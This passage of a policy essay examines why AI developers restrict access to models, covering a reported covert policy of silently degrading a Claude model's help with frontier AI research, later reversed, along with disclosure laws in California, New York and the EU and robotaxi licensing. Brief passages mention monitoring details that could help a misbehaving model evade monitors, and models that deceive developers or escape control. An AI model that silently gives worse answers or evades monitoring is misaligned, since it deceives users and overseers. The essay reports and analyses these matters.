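The system card described a fourth subject that the post left out. When users asked for help with frontier language-model development, such as the systems for training a large model or the design of AI chips, Fable would still answer, but less well. Anthropic might alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity while it worked, or use a lightly retrained version. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage, which said the limits "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected them to affect about three requests in 10,000, from fewer than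 one organisation in 1,000.

Anthropic explained that it worried about speeding up AI development in general, and in particular about helping other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards, though it was unsure how serious these risks were. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. It argued that technical limits would also stop people willing to break the terms.

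Jonathon Ready drew attention to the passage, which set off a dispute within hours. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) objected to a model that would corrupt its answers to slow research conflicting with Anthropic's goals. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported that the critics included safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic would pull further ahead.

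Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, objected mainly that Anthropic was inconsistent. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he asked why Anthropic was open about its limits on hacking and biology but didn't also use a visible classifier for AI research. Because of this difference, the limits on AI research looked to him like a way to protect a competitive position. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that other critics worried about outside testing, because an academic trying to measure Fable's skill at AI research might be measuring the hidden limits instead.

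*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also considers a possible defence of keeping safeguards silent. People who try to get round a safeguard often send thousands of variations and keep the ones that work. They can tell at once from a visible refusal that an attempt has failed, but they learn very little from a slightly worse answer. That argument applies at least as strongly to hacking and weapons, though, where Anthropic had made the limits visible. Silence also prevents users from reporting a classifier's mistakes, because they don't know it has misjudged them.

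Anthropic reversed course on 10 June, the day after the launch. A spokesperson apologised and told reporters, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Users would now see when flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, and programmers would get a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a fuller statement explaining the original choice. According to the statement, visible safeguards take time to build because users can probe them, so they have to be robust, whereas Anthropic could aim invisible limits more narrowly and launch quickly with few mistakes. The answer to Lambert's question may also be that a visible classifier for AI research would have taken longer to get right.

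Anthropic kept the limits and warned that the visible version might catch more harmless requests. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter said the answer was good enough that they would not have noticed the switch without the notice.

An Anthropic spokesperson also said, as a reason for the limits, that they protected an American and allied lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

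By the end of the week Anthropic had cited dangerous acceleration, its terms of service and national security, and critics had added protection from rivals. Any of these four motives would lead a company to give competitors less help, so the restriction alone doesn't show which were behind it. Anthropic had raised the acceleration worry in a risk report in February, four months before anyone complained, so the company probably didn't invent it as an excuse. But a heading in the system card calls the limits "competitive use safeguards", and their scope matches a clause in the terms of service that is meant to stop competition.

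The card's test results support the safety reason moderately at best. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, and it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. A smaller speed-up could still matter to a rival with poor safeguards. A better test would be whether Anthropic exempts a competitor whose safeguards match its own. If it is worried about developers without adequate safeguards, it has no reason to refuse that competitor, whereas a company protecting its market would still refuse.

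Voluntary disclosure matters here because hardly anyone would have known about the limits without it. A slight weakening of three answers in 10,000 is very hard to notice from outside, at least without careful statistical work. Anthropic described the limits, their rough frequency and its reasons for them before any customer had complained, and public criticism led it to change the policy in about a day.

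But a customer who read only the launch post would have been misled. The promise to inform users was true of the three subjects listed, and nothing suggested that there was a fourth. That comes close to a half-truth. The company also suffered for what it disclosed rather than for what it concealed, so a competitor considering similar limits could conclude that it should leave them out of the system card as well as the launch post.

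Companies can also change the documents they publish voluntarily. Anthropic replaced the disputed passage on 11 June and recorded the change in a log at the front of the card. Stelling and colleagues criticise safety frameworks for lacking such logs, so Anthropic deserves some credit. But the log doesn't reproduce the old wording, so readers who want it have to rely on copies that critics made.

### Did Anthropic owe a risk discussion?

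A company that makes a voluntary promise usually also decides what the promise means. In early 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to regular Risk Reports on its models. If it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model between reports, it had to "publish a discussion (in our System Card or elsewhere)" of how the model changed the analysis. A similar duty applied to models in internal use that posed "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". Anthropic had 30 days to meet that duty, starting when it determined that a model qualified.

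Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February. It announced the model and published the risk discussion on 7 April. According to the announcement, many partner companies had by then been using the model for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic probably broke its policy by giving those partners access before publishing the discussion.

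The dispute is about the meaning of "publicly deploy", which the policy did not define. Anthropic quoted this duty in the April system card when it explained its risk assessment, although the model was still closed to the general public. That suggests it counted a release to selected organisations as public. If so, it is hard to argue that the earlier release to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft was not. One commenter thought it more natural to call a deployment public only if ordinary people can use the model, and suspected that Anthropic had copied the paragraph from an earlier card without much thought. Another, who had lost patience with this sort of defence, argued that a company that doesn't want to be held to ambiguous promises should stop making them.

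The post is less conclusive about the 30-day rule. A determination on 24 February would have made the discussion due by 25 March, but the policy set no deadline for the determination, so Anthropic could have delayed the duty by deciding later. It is also unclear whether Mythos Preview qualified, because Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and readers can disagree about whether a small increase is significant. Claude Opus 4.6, which was consulted for the post, found a stronger case against Anthropic than the post makes.

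The post includes arguments Anthropic might make in its defence, but no reply from the company. By June, Anthropic was summarising the duty differently, saying it had to publish an analysis of any model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it had already analysed in public. This summary doesn't mention public deployment or settle whether the early access in March should have counted.

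The post describes all this as a minor matter for safety, except as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist. It matters more for interpreting restrictions. If a company has to explain a model's risks only after a public release, it can delay the explanation by limiting the release. Nothing suggests that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for that purpose, but a badly drafted disclosure promise can give a company one more reason to restrict access.

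### What a statement of reasons could contain

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) proposes a release memorandum for decisions about dangerous models. Withholding a model delays only those who can't get an equivalent elsewhere. A government's hackers may steal a model or use a foreign one, while a small hospital's security staff go without. The company should therefore say whom it expects to delay, and for how long.

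Take the common claim that early access for selected defenders gives them a head start. It does so only if they finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ per year, and the head start lasts τ years. If both events are equally likely at any moment and independent of each other, the chance of success is

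$$P=\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

The fraction is the chance that defenders win a race with no time limit, and the bracket is the chance that one side finishes before the head start ends. If defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers three months (λ = 4), a one-year head start works 11% of the time. If defenders need about five months (μ = 2.5) and attackers about a year (λ = 0.95), it works 70% of the time. These rates are illustrations, and Commey notes that nobody has measured the real ones. But if a company published its estimates, outsiders could check them a year later by counting the repairs its partners had made.

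The memorandum would state the period the decision covers and the groups it affects. For each group, it would estimate the chance of obtaining the capability with and without the restriction, and give evidence of how well the group could use access for attacks or protection. It would also list the events that would reopen the decision. Commey suggests four: a new foreign open-weight model, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that users have removed the safeguards, and a failure to deliver promised protections.

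A fair account of restrictions would include the harm they do to legitimate users. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in to its own systems. Commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' commands because the models' safeguards treated the commands as an attack, so the team ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead. Commey wants providers to track refusals like these.

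Commey also lists what a developer gains from controlled access whether or not it delays attackers: subscription revenue, dependent users, data on how people use the model, and power over the products that others build on it. The developer gets these benefits even when its safety reason is sincere. If a company keeps a restriction even though its memorandum shows little delay to attackers, these benefits become a more plausible explanation for the restriction.

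Models that a company uses but doesn't sell raise a similar problem. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) proposes questions about the models that developers use for their own research and engineering. The questions cover how these models are related to the public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, what tasks they do, and whether they work without human guidance for minutes, hours or days. They also cover what share of the company's internal computing the models use, which uses the company has forbidden, and how it has tested its safeguards.

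The purpose is to let outsiders judge the risks of internal use, but the answers would also help explain why a model is not on sale. If a model scores well and runs unsupervised for days inside the company, the company can hardly be withholding it because it doesn't work. They would be less useful for distinguishing a capacity shortage from a wish to keep an advantage, because heavy internal use is consistent with both.

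Both proposals are based on publishing details that events could contradict, and the same idea can apply to each of the five possible causes of a restriction.

| Stated cause | Details that outsiders could check | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Capability shortfall | The error rate on the task, and the rate at which the company would launch | Rivals can advertise the weakness |
| Safety shortfall | Who might misuse the model, how soon they could get an equivalent, and what kind of safeguard is missing | Attackers learn where to look |
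| Capacity shortage | How the company divides its computing power, and when it expects more | Rivals learn its plans |
| Commercial choice | The price or contract term that the restriction protects | A weaker bargaining position |
| Legal bar | The article of the law, and the change that would satisfy it | It may concede a point that it wants to dispute |

### Security, trade secrets and competition

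Charnock and colleagues take most of the drawbacks in the last column seriously. They add that a detailed account of how a company monitors its models could help a misbehaving model avoid the monitors, and that frequent testing takes staff and machines away from other work.

Their main answer is to give the public a summary and show auditors and regulators the rest in confidence. A company could also publish sensitive facts after a delay, or report computing power as a proportion instead of a number of chips. It could update its test scores after each major change to an internal model, or every 90 days if that came sooner. Developers already do some of this. Anthropic has shown internal documents to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and has said publicly that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive on average.

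Competition is harder to deal with. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might hurry to do the same, and a disclosure meant to make the race safer would speed it up. Charnock and colleagues would share such figures only with regulators or with outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. Customers would have to trust an auditor who had seen the figures, but the auditor could at least tell them whether the company's public reason for restricting access was consistent with its records.

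## What laws require developers to report

California and the European Union require AI developers to report on their most powerful models, and New York will do so from January 2027. Six American companies have also made related promises to the White House. These laws and promises are mainly about danger. They produce information, such as risk assessments and lists of forbidden uses, that outsiders can compare with a company's own explanation for restricting access, but none of them requires a developer to say why it has kept a model or feature from a country, a group of customers or a kind of task.

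Listing a restriction, assessing a risk and explaining a decision are separate duties. Suppose a company reports that its model refuses to write attack code, and also publishes the model's score on a hacking test. It has listed a restriction and assessed a risk, but readers still don't know whether it blocks these requests because of the score or because it sells the same ability to a few large customers at a higher price.

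### California's transparency reports

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the model's release date, supported languages, output types, and intended uses, a way to contact the developer, and "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its safety framework.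 It can put all of this in a system card. The National Law Review lists the transparency report among the duties already in effect, so companies must now publish some of what they used to put in these cards by choice.

The words about restrictions clearly cover a task that the developer forbids to everyone. They less clearly cover a limit on countries or customers, which restricts who may use the model rather than what they may use it for. They don't cover a term in one customer's private contract, because it isn't generally applicable. Outsiders can also use the list of languages as a clue. If it omits Danish, the model's poor performance in Danish becomes a more likely reason that the developer hasn't launched it in Denmark, although the law doesn't define how well a model must perform in a language to "support" it.

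Fable 5's limits on helping with AI research were arguably a restriction of this kind, because they applied to anyone who asked for that help. If so, Anthropic was legally required to publish them, and could lawfully do so in the system card. SB 53 did not require the company to repeat them in the launch post that most customers read, or to give its reasons for them.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. This is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring an explanation of these decisions, but the same description of a procedure may fit many different decisions. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, but it doesn't have to give reasons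 for a decision it makes under the framework.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 requires developers to assess only catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

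Many ordinary reasons for restricting a product fall far short of the definition of catastrophic risk. A company that withholds a travel assistant because it books the wrong flights, for example, has no such risk to report. The definition also seems to exclude a model that helps a criminal who directs each step of a hacking attack, because a human is overseeing the work, even though that is a good reason to restrict the model. A company could therefore comply with the law while disclosing little in its transparency report about the danger that led to a restriction.

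Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The public cannot get these documents through a records request. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised incident totals, so a reader may learn that an incident happened but not which model it involved or whether the developer then withheld that model.

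### Redactions and false statements

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is more useful than an unmarked omission because readers can see that something is missing.

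SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. A company might break the law by falsely announcing that its model could help terrorists build a weapon, but probably not by falsely blaming a European regulation or a chip shortage, unless that explanation also hid a catastrophic risk. A specific claim about catastrophic risk therefore deserves slightly more trust than the same company's other reasons, but a vague reference to "safety" deserves little extra trust.

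The penalty is too small to add much deterrence. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, and only from large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. If, as before, a false reason is worth $10 million to a company and the chance of exposure is 5%, a $1 million penalty costs the company $50,000 on average. It would deter the lie only if exposure also brought much larger losses, such as from customers leaving or investors suing.

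### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees often know why their company restricted a model. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting certain concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate, or retaliate against them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's reporting rules.

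Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. They must also share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director whom the employee accuses. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

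A safety engineer could use these protections to report that an official claim about weapons risk was false. A sales manager who knew that "safety" was an excuse for a high price would have much less protection, because the manager is not a covered employee and a purely commercial decision doesn't violate SB 53. Older California whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53. The new protections don't cover telling a journalist, and the state keeps employees' reports out of public records, so a report may correct the Attorney General's understanding of a restriction without the public learning about it.

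### New York's version

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), largely copies SB 53. It uses the same size thresholds and the same definitions of deployment and catastrophic risk, requires the same items in the transparency report, and allows the same redactions. It applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

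Some duties are stricter. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. Large developers again send summaries of internal-use risk, but to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, every quarter unless the office agrees to another schedule. They also file a statement of their owners, which for a private company includes everyone with a stake of 5% or more. This could point to a commercial motive if, for example, a part-owner competes with customers the developer turns away. But the office has to publish only the names of the developers that filed.

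The final version also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, but the bill's text allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, the main penalties apply only to large developers.

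The bill also lets the New York office consider more reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, so New York could extend its reporting duties without passing another law. California's office has no comparable general power under SB 53.

### The European Union's model reports

The EU's AI Act imposes some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and more on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A provider can show that it complies by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. The Code is voluntary, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains, but a company that doesn't sign it must still meet the Act's duties and show compliance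 some other way.

All providers keep technical documentation, which includes the model's acceptable-use policy. Under the Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), they share relevant parts with companies that build products on the model, and give information to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, when it asks. The Act also requires them to publish a summary of their training content.

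Signatories whose models have systemic risk write a safety framework that sets out how much risk they will accept, why, and what safeguards each level of risk requires. The framework must also describe whether and how outsiders such as governments influence the decision to go ahead with a model. That could matter when a government intervenes, as the White House did with Anthropic in June 2026. Signatories confirm the framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

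The company then carries out a full risk assessment. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses them again. Before launch, it sends the AI Office a model report. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes this report as covering the risks identified, their analysis and the mitigations. If the company limits access to reduce a risk, that limit is a mitigation and belongs in the report, so the AI Office may learn that the restriction exists for safety. The report has no obvious place for restrictions meant to save chips or raise prices.

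Signatories also report serious incidents. According to BCLP, they have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The full frameworks and model reports stay confidential, but the Code calls for public summaries, with sensitive details removed, where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

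SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* reports that the AI Office's enforcement powers begin in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those duties apply to systems used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and are separate from the duties for general-purpose models.

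Under the AI Act, a company that never places a model on the EU market doesn't have to send the AI Office a model report on it, so the Act produces the least information about the models Europeans can't use. It does little more to explain missing features. Europeans can use other products built on Gemini models, but when Google withheld Gemini Tasks, the AI Act didn't require it to say whether the cause was privacy law, the Digital Markets Act or the product itself.

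### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outsider to assess it, and report to an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

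*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists three steps the companies agreed to take by 31 December 2026: forming the internal team, hiring the external auditor, and announcing a roadmap and timeline for technical controls. The companies are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by then, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

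An auditor who examined a company's safeguards might find that its safety reason for a restriction was false. But the findings go to the board, and the accord doesn't commit the company to publish them. An audit of safety controls also wouldn't normally cover pricing or chip supply. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. It's a fair question, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and stands to gain from stricter rules about who may do audits.

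### Models that few or no outsiders can use

SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, even to a single customer. Under the law, a developer deploys a model as soon as it lets any outsider use, copy or modify it, or build it into other software. Access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment.

Under Anthropic's own policy, critics and defenders disagreed about whether giving Mythos Preview to selected partners counted as "publicly" deploying it. SB 53's definition doesn't use that word, so the question would instead be whether the partners received the model mainly to evaluate it or to use it. A bank that uses a new model to search its own software for flaws may be doing both.

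A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it never releases. Under the American state laws, large developers must still send confidential summaries of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use, but a company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. That company might be breaking its own framework, which must describe how it assesses internal use. In the EU, a signatory must take account of the models it is developing or using when it writes its framework, but it does not have to submit a separate model report for a model it never places on the market.

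| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer list a restriction? | Yes, publicly, if it is a general limit on uses | Same as California | Use policies go into confidential documentation, and access limits that reduce risk into the model report | No |
| Must it assess a risk? | Yes, catastrophic risk, if it is a large developer | Same as California | Yes, systemic risk, before launch | It promises to monitor abilities and alignment |
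| Must it explain why it withheld a model or feature? | No | No | No, but the AI Office may see that a limit is a safety measure | No |
| Does a model that is never released trigger a duty? | Confidential risk summaries and incident reports | The same, plus an ownership statement | No model report, but the framework takes account of it | The promised controls start during training |
| Does access for selected partners trigger a duty? | Yes, unless it is mainly for development or evaluation | Same as California | Yes, if it places the model on the EU market | The promised controls apply |
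| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

### A model for 50 companies in one country

Tamarack, a fictional Californian developer, has annual revenue of $2 billion. It used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train Juniper, a model that finds flaws in software, and sells it only to 50 companies in Germany. Tamarack has only enough chips for 50 customers, but it tells journalists that Juniper is too powerful for general release.

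SB 53 requires Tamarack to publish a transparency report by the day the first customer gets access to Juniper. The public would learn from it that Juniper exists, when it was released, what it is for, which languages it supports and which uses Tamarack prohibits for all customers. The report would also summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outsiders took part in them. It might not reveal that Juniper has only 50 customers or that all are German, because neither fact is clearly a restriction on uses.

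The risk summary is the best test of Tamarack's story. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds between a safety shortfall and a capacity shortage, and the summary reports a low risk. If the analyst considers that finding 80% likely under a capacity shortage and 20% likely under a safety shortfall, the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of the capacity shortage. But the analyst should check what the assessors assumed. If they rated the risk low because only 50 vetted companies could use Juniper, the finding would be about as likely under either cause, and the odds would hardly change.

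Selling in Germany also places Juniper on the EU market. If Tamarack has signed the Code, the AI Office receives its unredacted framework and, before the first sale, a model report. If Tamarack had limited sales for safety, the limit would appear among the mitigations. If it didn't appear there, the AI Office would have good reason to doubt the story in the press. The public could draw the same conclusion only if a published summary described the mitigations in some detail. The AI Office would still have to guess the real cause, because nothing requires Tamarack to report how many spare chips it has.

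If the 50 companies were American, California would require the same transparency report, but the EU would get no model report. If they had received Juniper mainly to test it, California wouldn't require a transparency report either. If Tamarack had kept Juniper for its own engineers, California's Office of Emergency Services would receive a summary of any assessment of internal-use risk, and the public might never learn that the model exists.

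### Should developers have to give reasons?

Both state legislatures justified mandatory reporting with the finding that voluntary reports were inconsistent and sometimes inadequate. Companies' explanations for restricting access have the same problems. A legal duty to give reasons would require companies that now stay silent to explain themselves as others do, and a penalty for lying would make the explanations more credible than a spokesperson's remark.

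Such reporting would also help governments judge their own laws. If ten developers told the AI Office that the same article of a privacy law had stopped a launch, legislators would know which provision to examine. They would also have reason to doubt a company that blamed the law in the press but left it out of its official filing.

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. Google added 184 markets to Gemini Tasks in one day, and a separate explanation for every product, country and subscription type would produce thousands of pages that few people would read. A rule could instead let a company give one explanation for all the places it left out for the same reason, and could exempt small developers and short delays. Lawyers would still have to review each explanation, which might lead some companies to launch later.

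A stronger objection is that publishing detailed reasons for a safety restriction carries a security risk. In SB 53, the legislature justified keeping some reports secret on similar grounds, because disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Developers could file the reasons confidentially, but the agency that receives them may lack the staff to check them.

The hardest problem for reporting rules is boilerplate. A company could write in every report that it restricts access "for technical, legal and commercial reasons", and this would nearly always be true. A regulator could seldom prove that the company had put the wrong reason first. A rule could instead require details that can be checked against later events, such as the article of the law involved or the amount of extra computing power that would end the restriction.

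Politicians have so far favoured lighter duties. California's governor vetoed a broader AI safety bill in 2024, and a California State Assembly analysis says the bill's successor, SB 53, takes a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents this approach as a way to build the evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology's development. This defence is reasonable, but reports that omit the reasons for restrictions will supply little evidence about whether those restrictions are justified.

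As a modest experiment, large developers could tell a regulator in confidence which of the five causes led to each major restriction on a frontier model, and what would allow them to lift it. The regulator could publish totals and investigate claims that conflicted with a company's risk assessments. New York's office might be able to try this under its existing power to add reporting requirements. Any new requirement has to serve safety and transparency, so the office could more easily demand the evidence behind a safety reason than ask a company about its prices.

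## Restrictions written into licences: robotaxis and AI prescribing

The laws on frontier models let developers restrict access without giving a reason. Some other AI products need a licence, which sets out many of their restrictions. Before a company can sell rides in robotaxis (self-driving taxis), it has to tell California where, when and in what weather the cars can operate. Utah lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments under medical supervision, which loosens as the system treats more patients. Outsiders can compare these written limits with what the companies do and the reasons they give.

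### Why a service area ends where it does

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of places, weather, speeds and hours in which its maker designed it to drive itself. A car designed for dry city streets is outside its domain on a snowy freeway. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, also counts road features and traffic conditions as part of the domain.

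The service area, where customers can get a ride, may be much smaller. Suppose a robotaxi company leaves out a hilly suburb. Its cars may cope badly with the fog there, its permit may stop at the suburb's boundary, or too few people there may want rides. The company may also have too few cars, the robotaxi equivalent of a capacity shortage. Spreading 100 cars over twice the area would halve the number per square mile, and customers would wait longer.

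Maps are another possible reason. Many robotaxis compare what their sensors detect with a detailed map that the company must prepare in advance and keep up to date, so every new district adds a continuing cost. A restriction based on this cost is hard to classify as purely technical or purely commercial. A more capable car might not need the map, but the company could also pay for the map and has decided the suburb wouldn't earn the money back.

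### What California requires companies to declare

Under rules California adopted in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Ordinary cars must cover 50,000 miles in each testing phase.

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists what a company must include in its commercial application. The company identifies the operational design domain and certifies that its cars can't drive themselves outside it. It also submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the cars don't pose an unreasonable risk. Outsiders can read a description of the domain in the guide that each driverless company must publish for police and firefighters.

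The company must also list common conditions, such as bad weather or certain types of road, in which its cars are "either designed to be incapable of operating or unable to operate reliably". This nearly forces the company to admit weaknesses, but the word "either" leaves the cause of each restriction unclear. A company that lists heavy fog may have seen its cars fail in fog, or it may have programmed them to avoid fog because testing there would cost too much.

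These declarations deserve more trust than a press statement. Company representatives sign the plans and reports under penalty of perjury, and the DMV can immediately suspend a company's permit for misrepresenting safety information. A suspension could cost a company that depends on its permit far more than the $1 million maximum penalty in SB 53.

A company needs fresh approval to add a district, a type of road or new hours, or to remove a condition from its list. It must update the safety case and drive 25,000 test miles across the intended domain. Twenty cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish in under two weeks, so the mileage rule alone can't explain a delay of many months. The DMV has 30 business days to tell an applicant whether anything is missing from its application. Outsiders can ask a company that blames a slow regulator when it submitted its application.

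The DMV can impose limits of its own by cutting the size of a fleet, closing a type of road to it, shortening its hours or requiring a person in the car. To get a limit lifted, the company submits data on how it has fixed the problem, and the DMV must agree once it is satisfied. The procedure is public, but the rules don't set a numerical target for the company to meet.

Permission can also be challenged in court. The Teamsters, a union that represents drivers, sued in August 2026 to have the new rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). A company that cites "legal uncertainty" for holding back in California can at least point to this lawsuit.

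### Waymo in San Diego

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, served 14 American cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Its passengers ride without a human monitor in the car. San Diego is an example of how dates can show whether a permit or something else caused a restriction.

In 2025 the DMV approved San Diego for Waymo's robotaxis, but Waymo also needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The commission gave its approval on 14 August 2026. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* that the decision also covered Sacramento and larger areas around San Francisco and Los Angeles. On 2 September Waymo began admitting people in San Diego who had signed up in advance, and on 14 October it opened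 the service to everyone (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

Waymo opened within three weeks of the commission's decision, which suggests that the missing permit had been holding it back. The permit doesn't explain the later delay in parts of San Diego, because it covered Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. La Jolla and two other San Diego districts opened to all users only in November, when the city's service area grew by 80%, according to The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026). Waymo had said in August that it would expand gradually rather than launch in every approved area at once (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*), but that statement doesn't explain why. Waymo may have been short of cars or maps, or it may have wanted more experience before sending cars into new streets.

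The expansion was part of a larger one. Fred Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported in October that Waymo was adding this coverage within a week in places as different as Nashville and Los Angeles. Because service grew at the same time under different local rules, a shared cause, such as better software or a delivery of new cars, is more likely.

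Freeways are a harder case. Murga (2026) reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that local transportation officials asked for more control over driverless cars in November, after a ban on Waymo on California freeways and an incident at a San Diego trolley station. A passenger whose car stays off the freeway might think it can't merge at high speed, or blame the ban. Both explanations could be right, because a regulator may close a type of road to a company's cars after seeing them drive badly on it.

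### Tesla in California, Texas and Nevada

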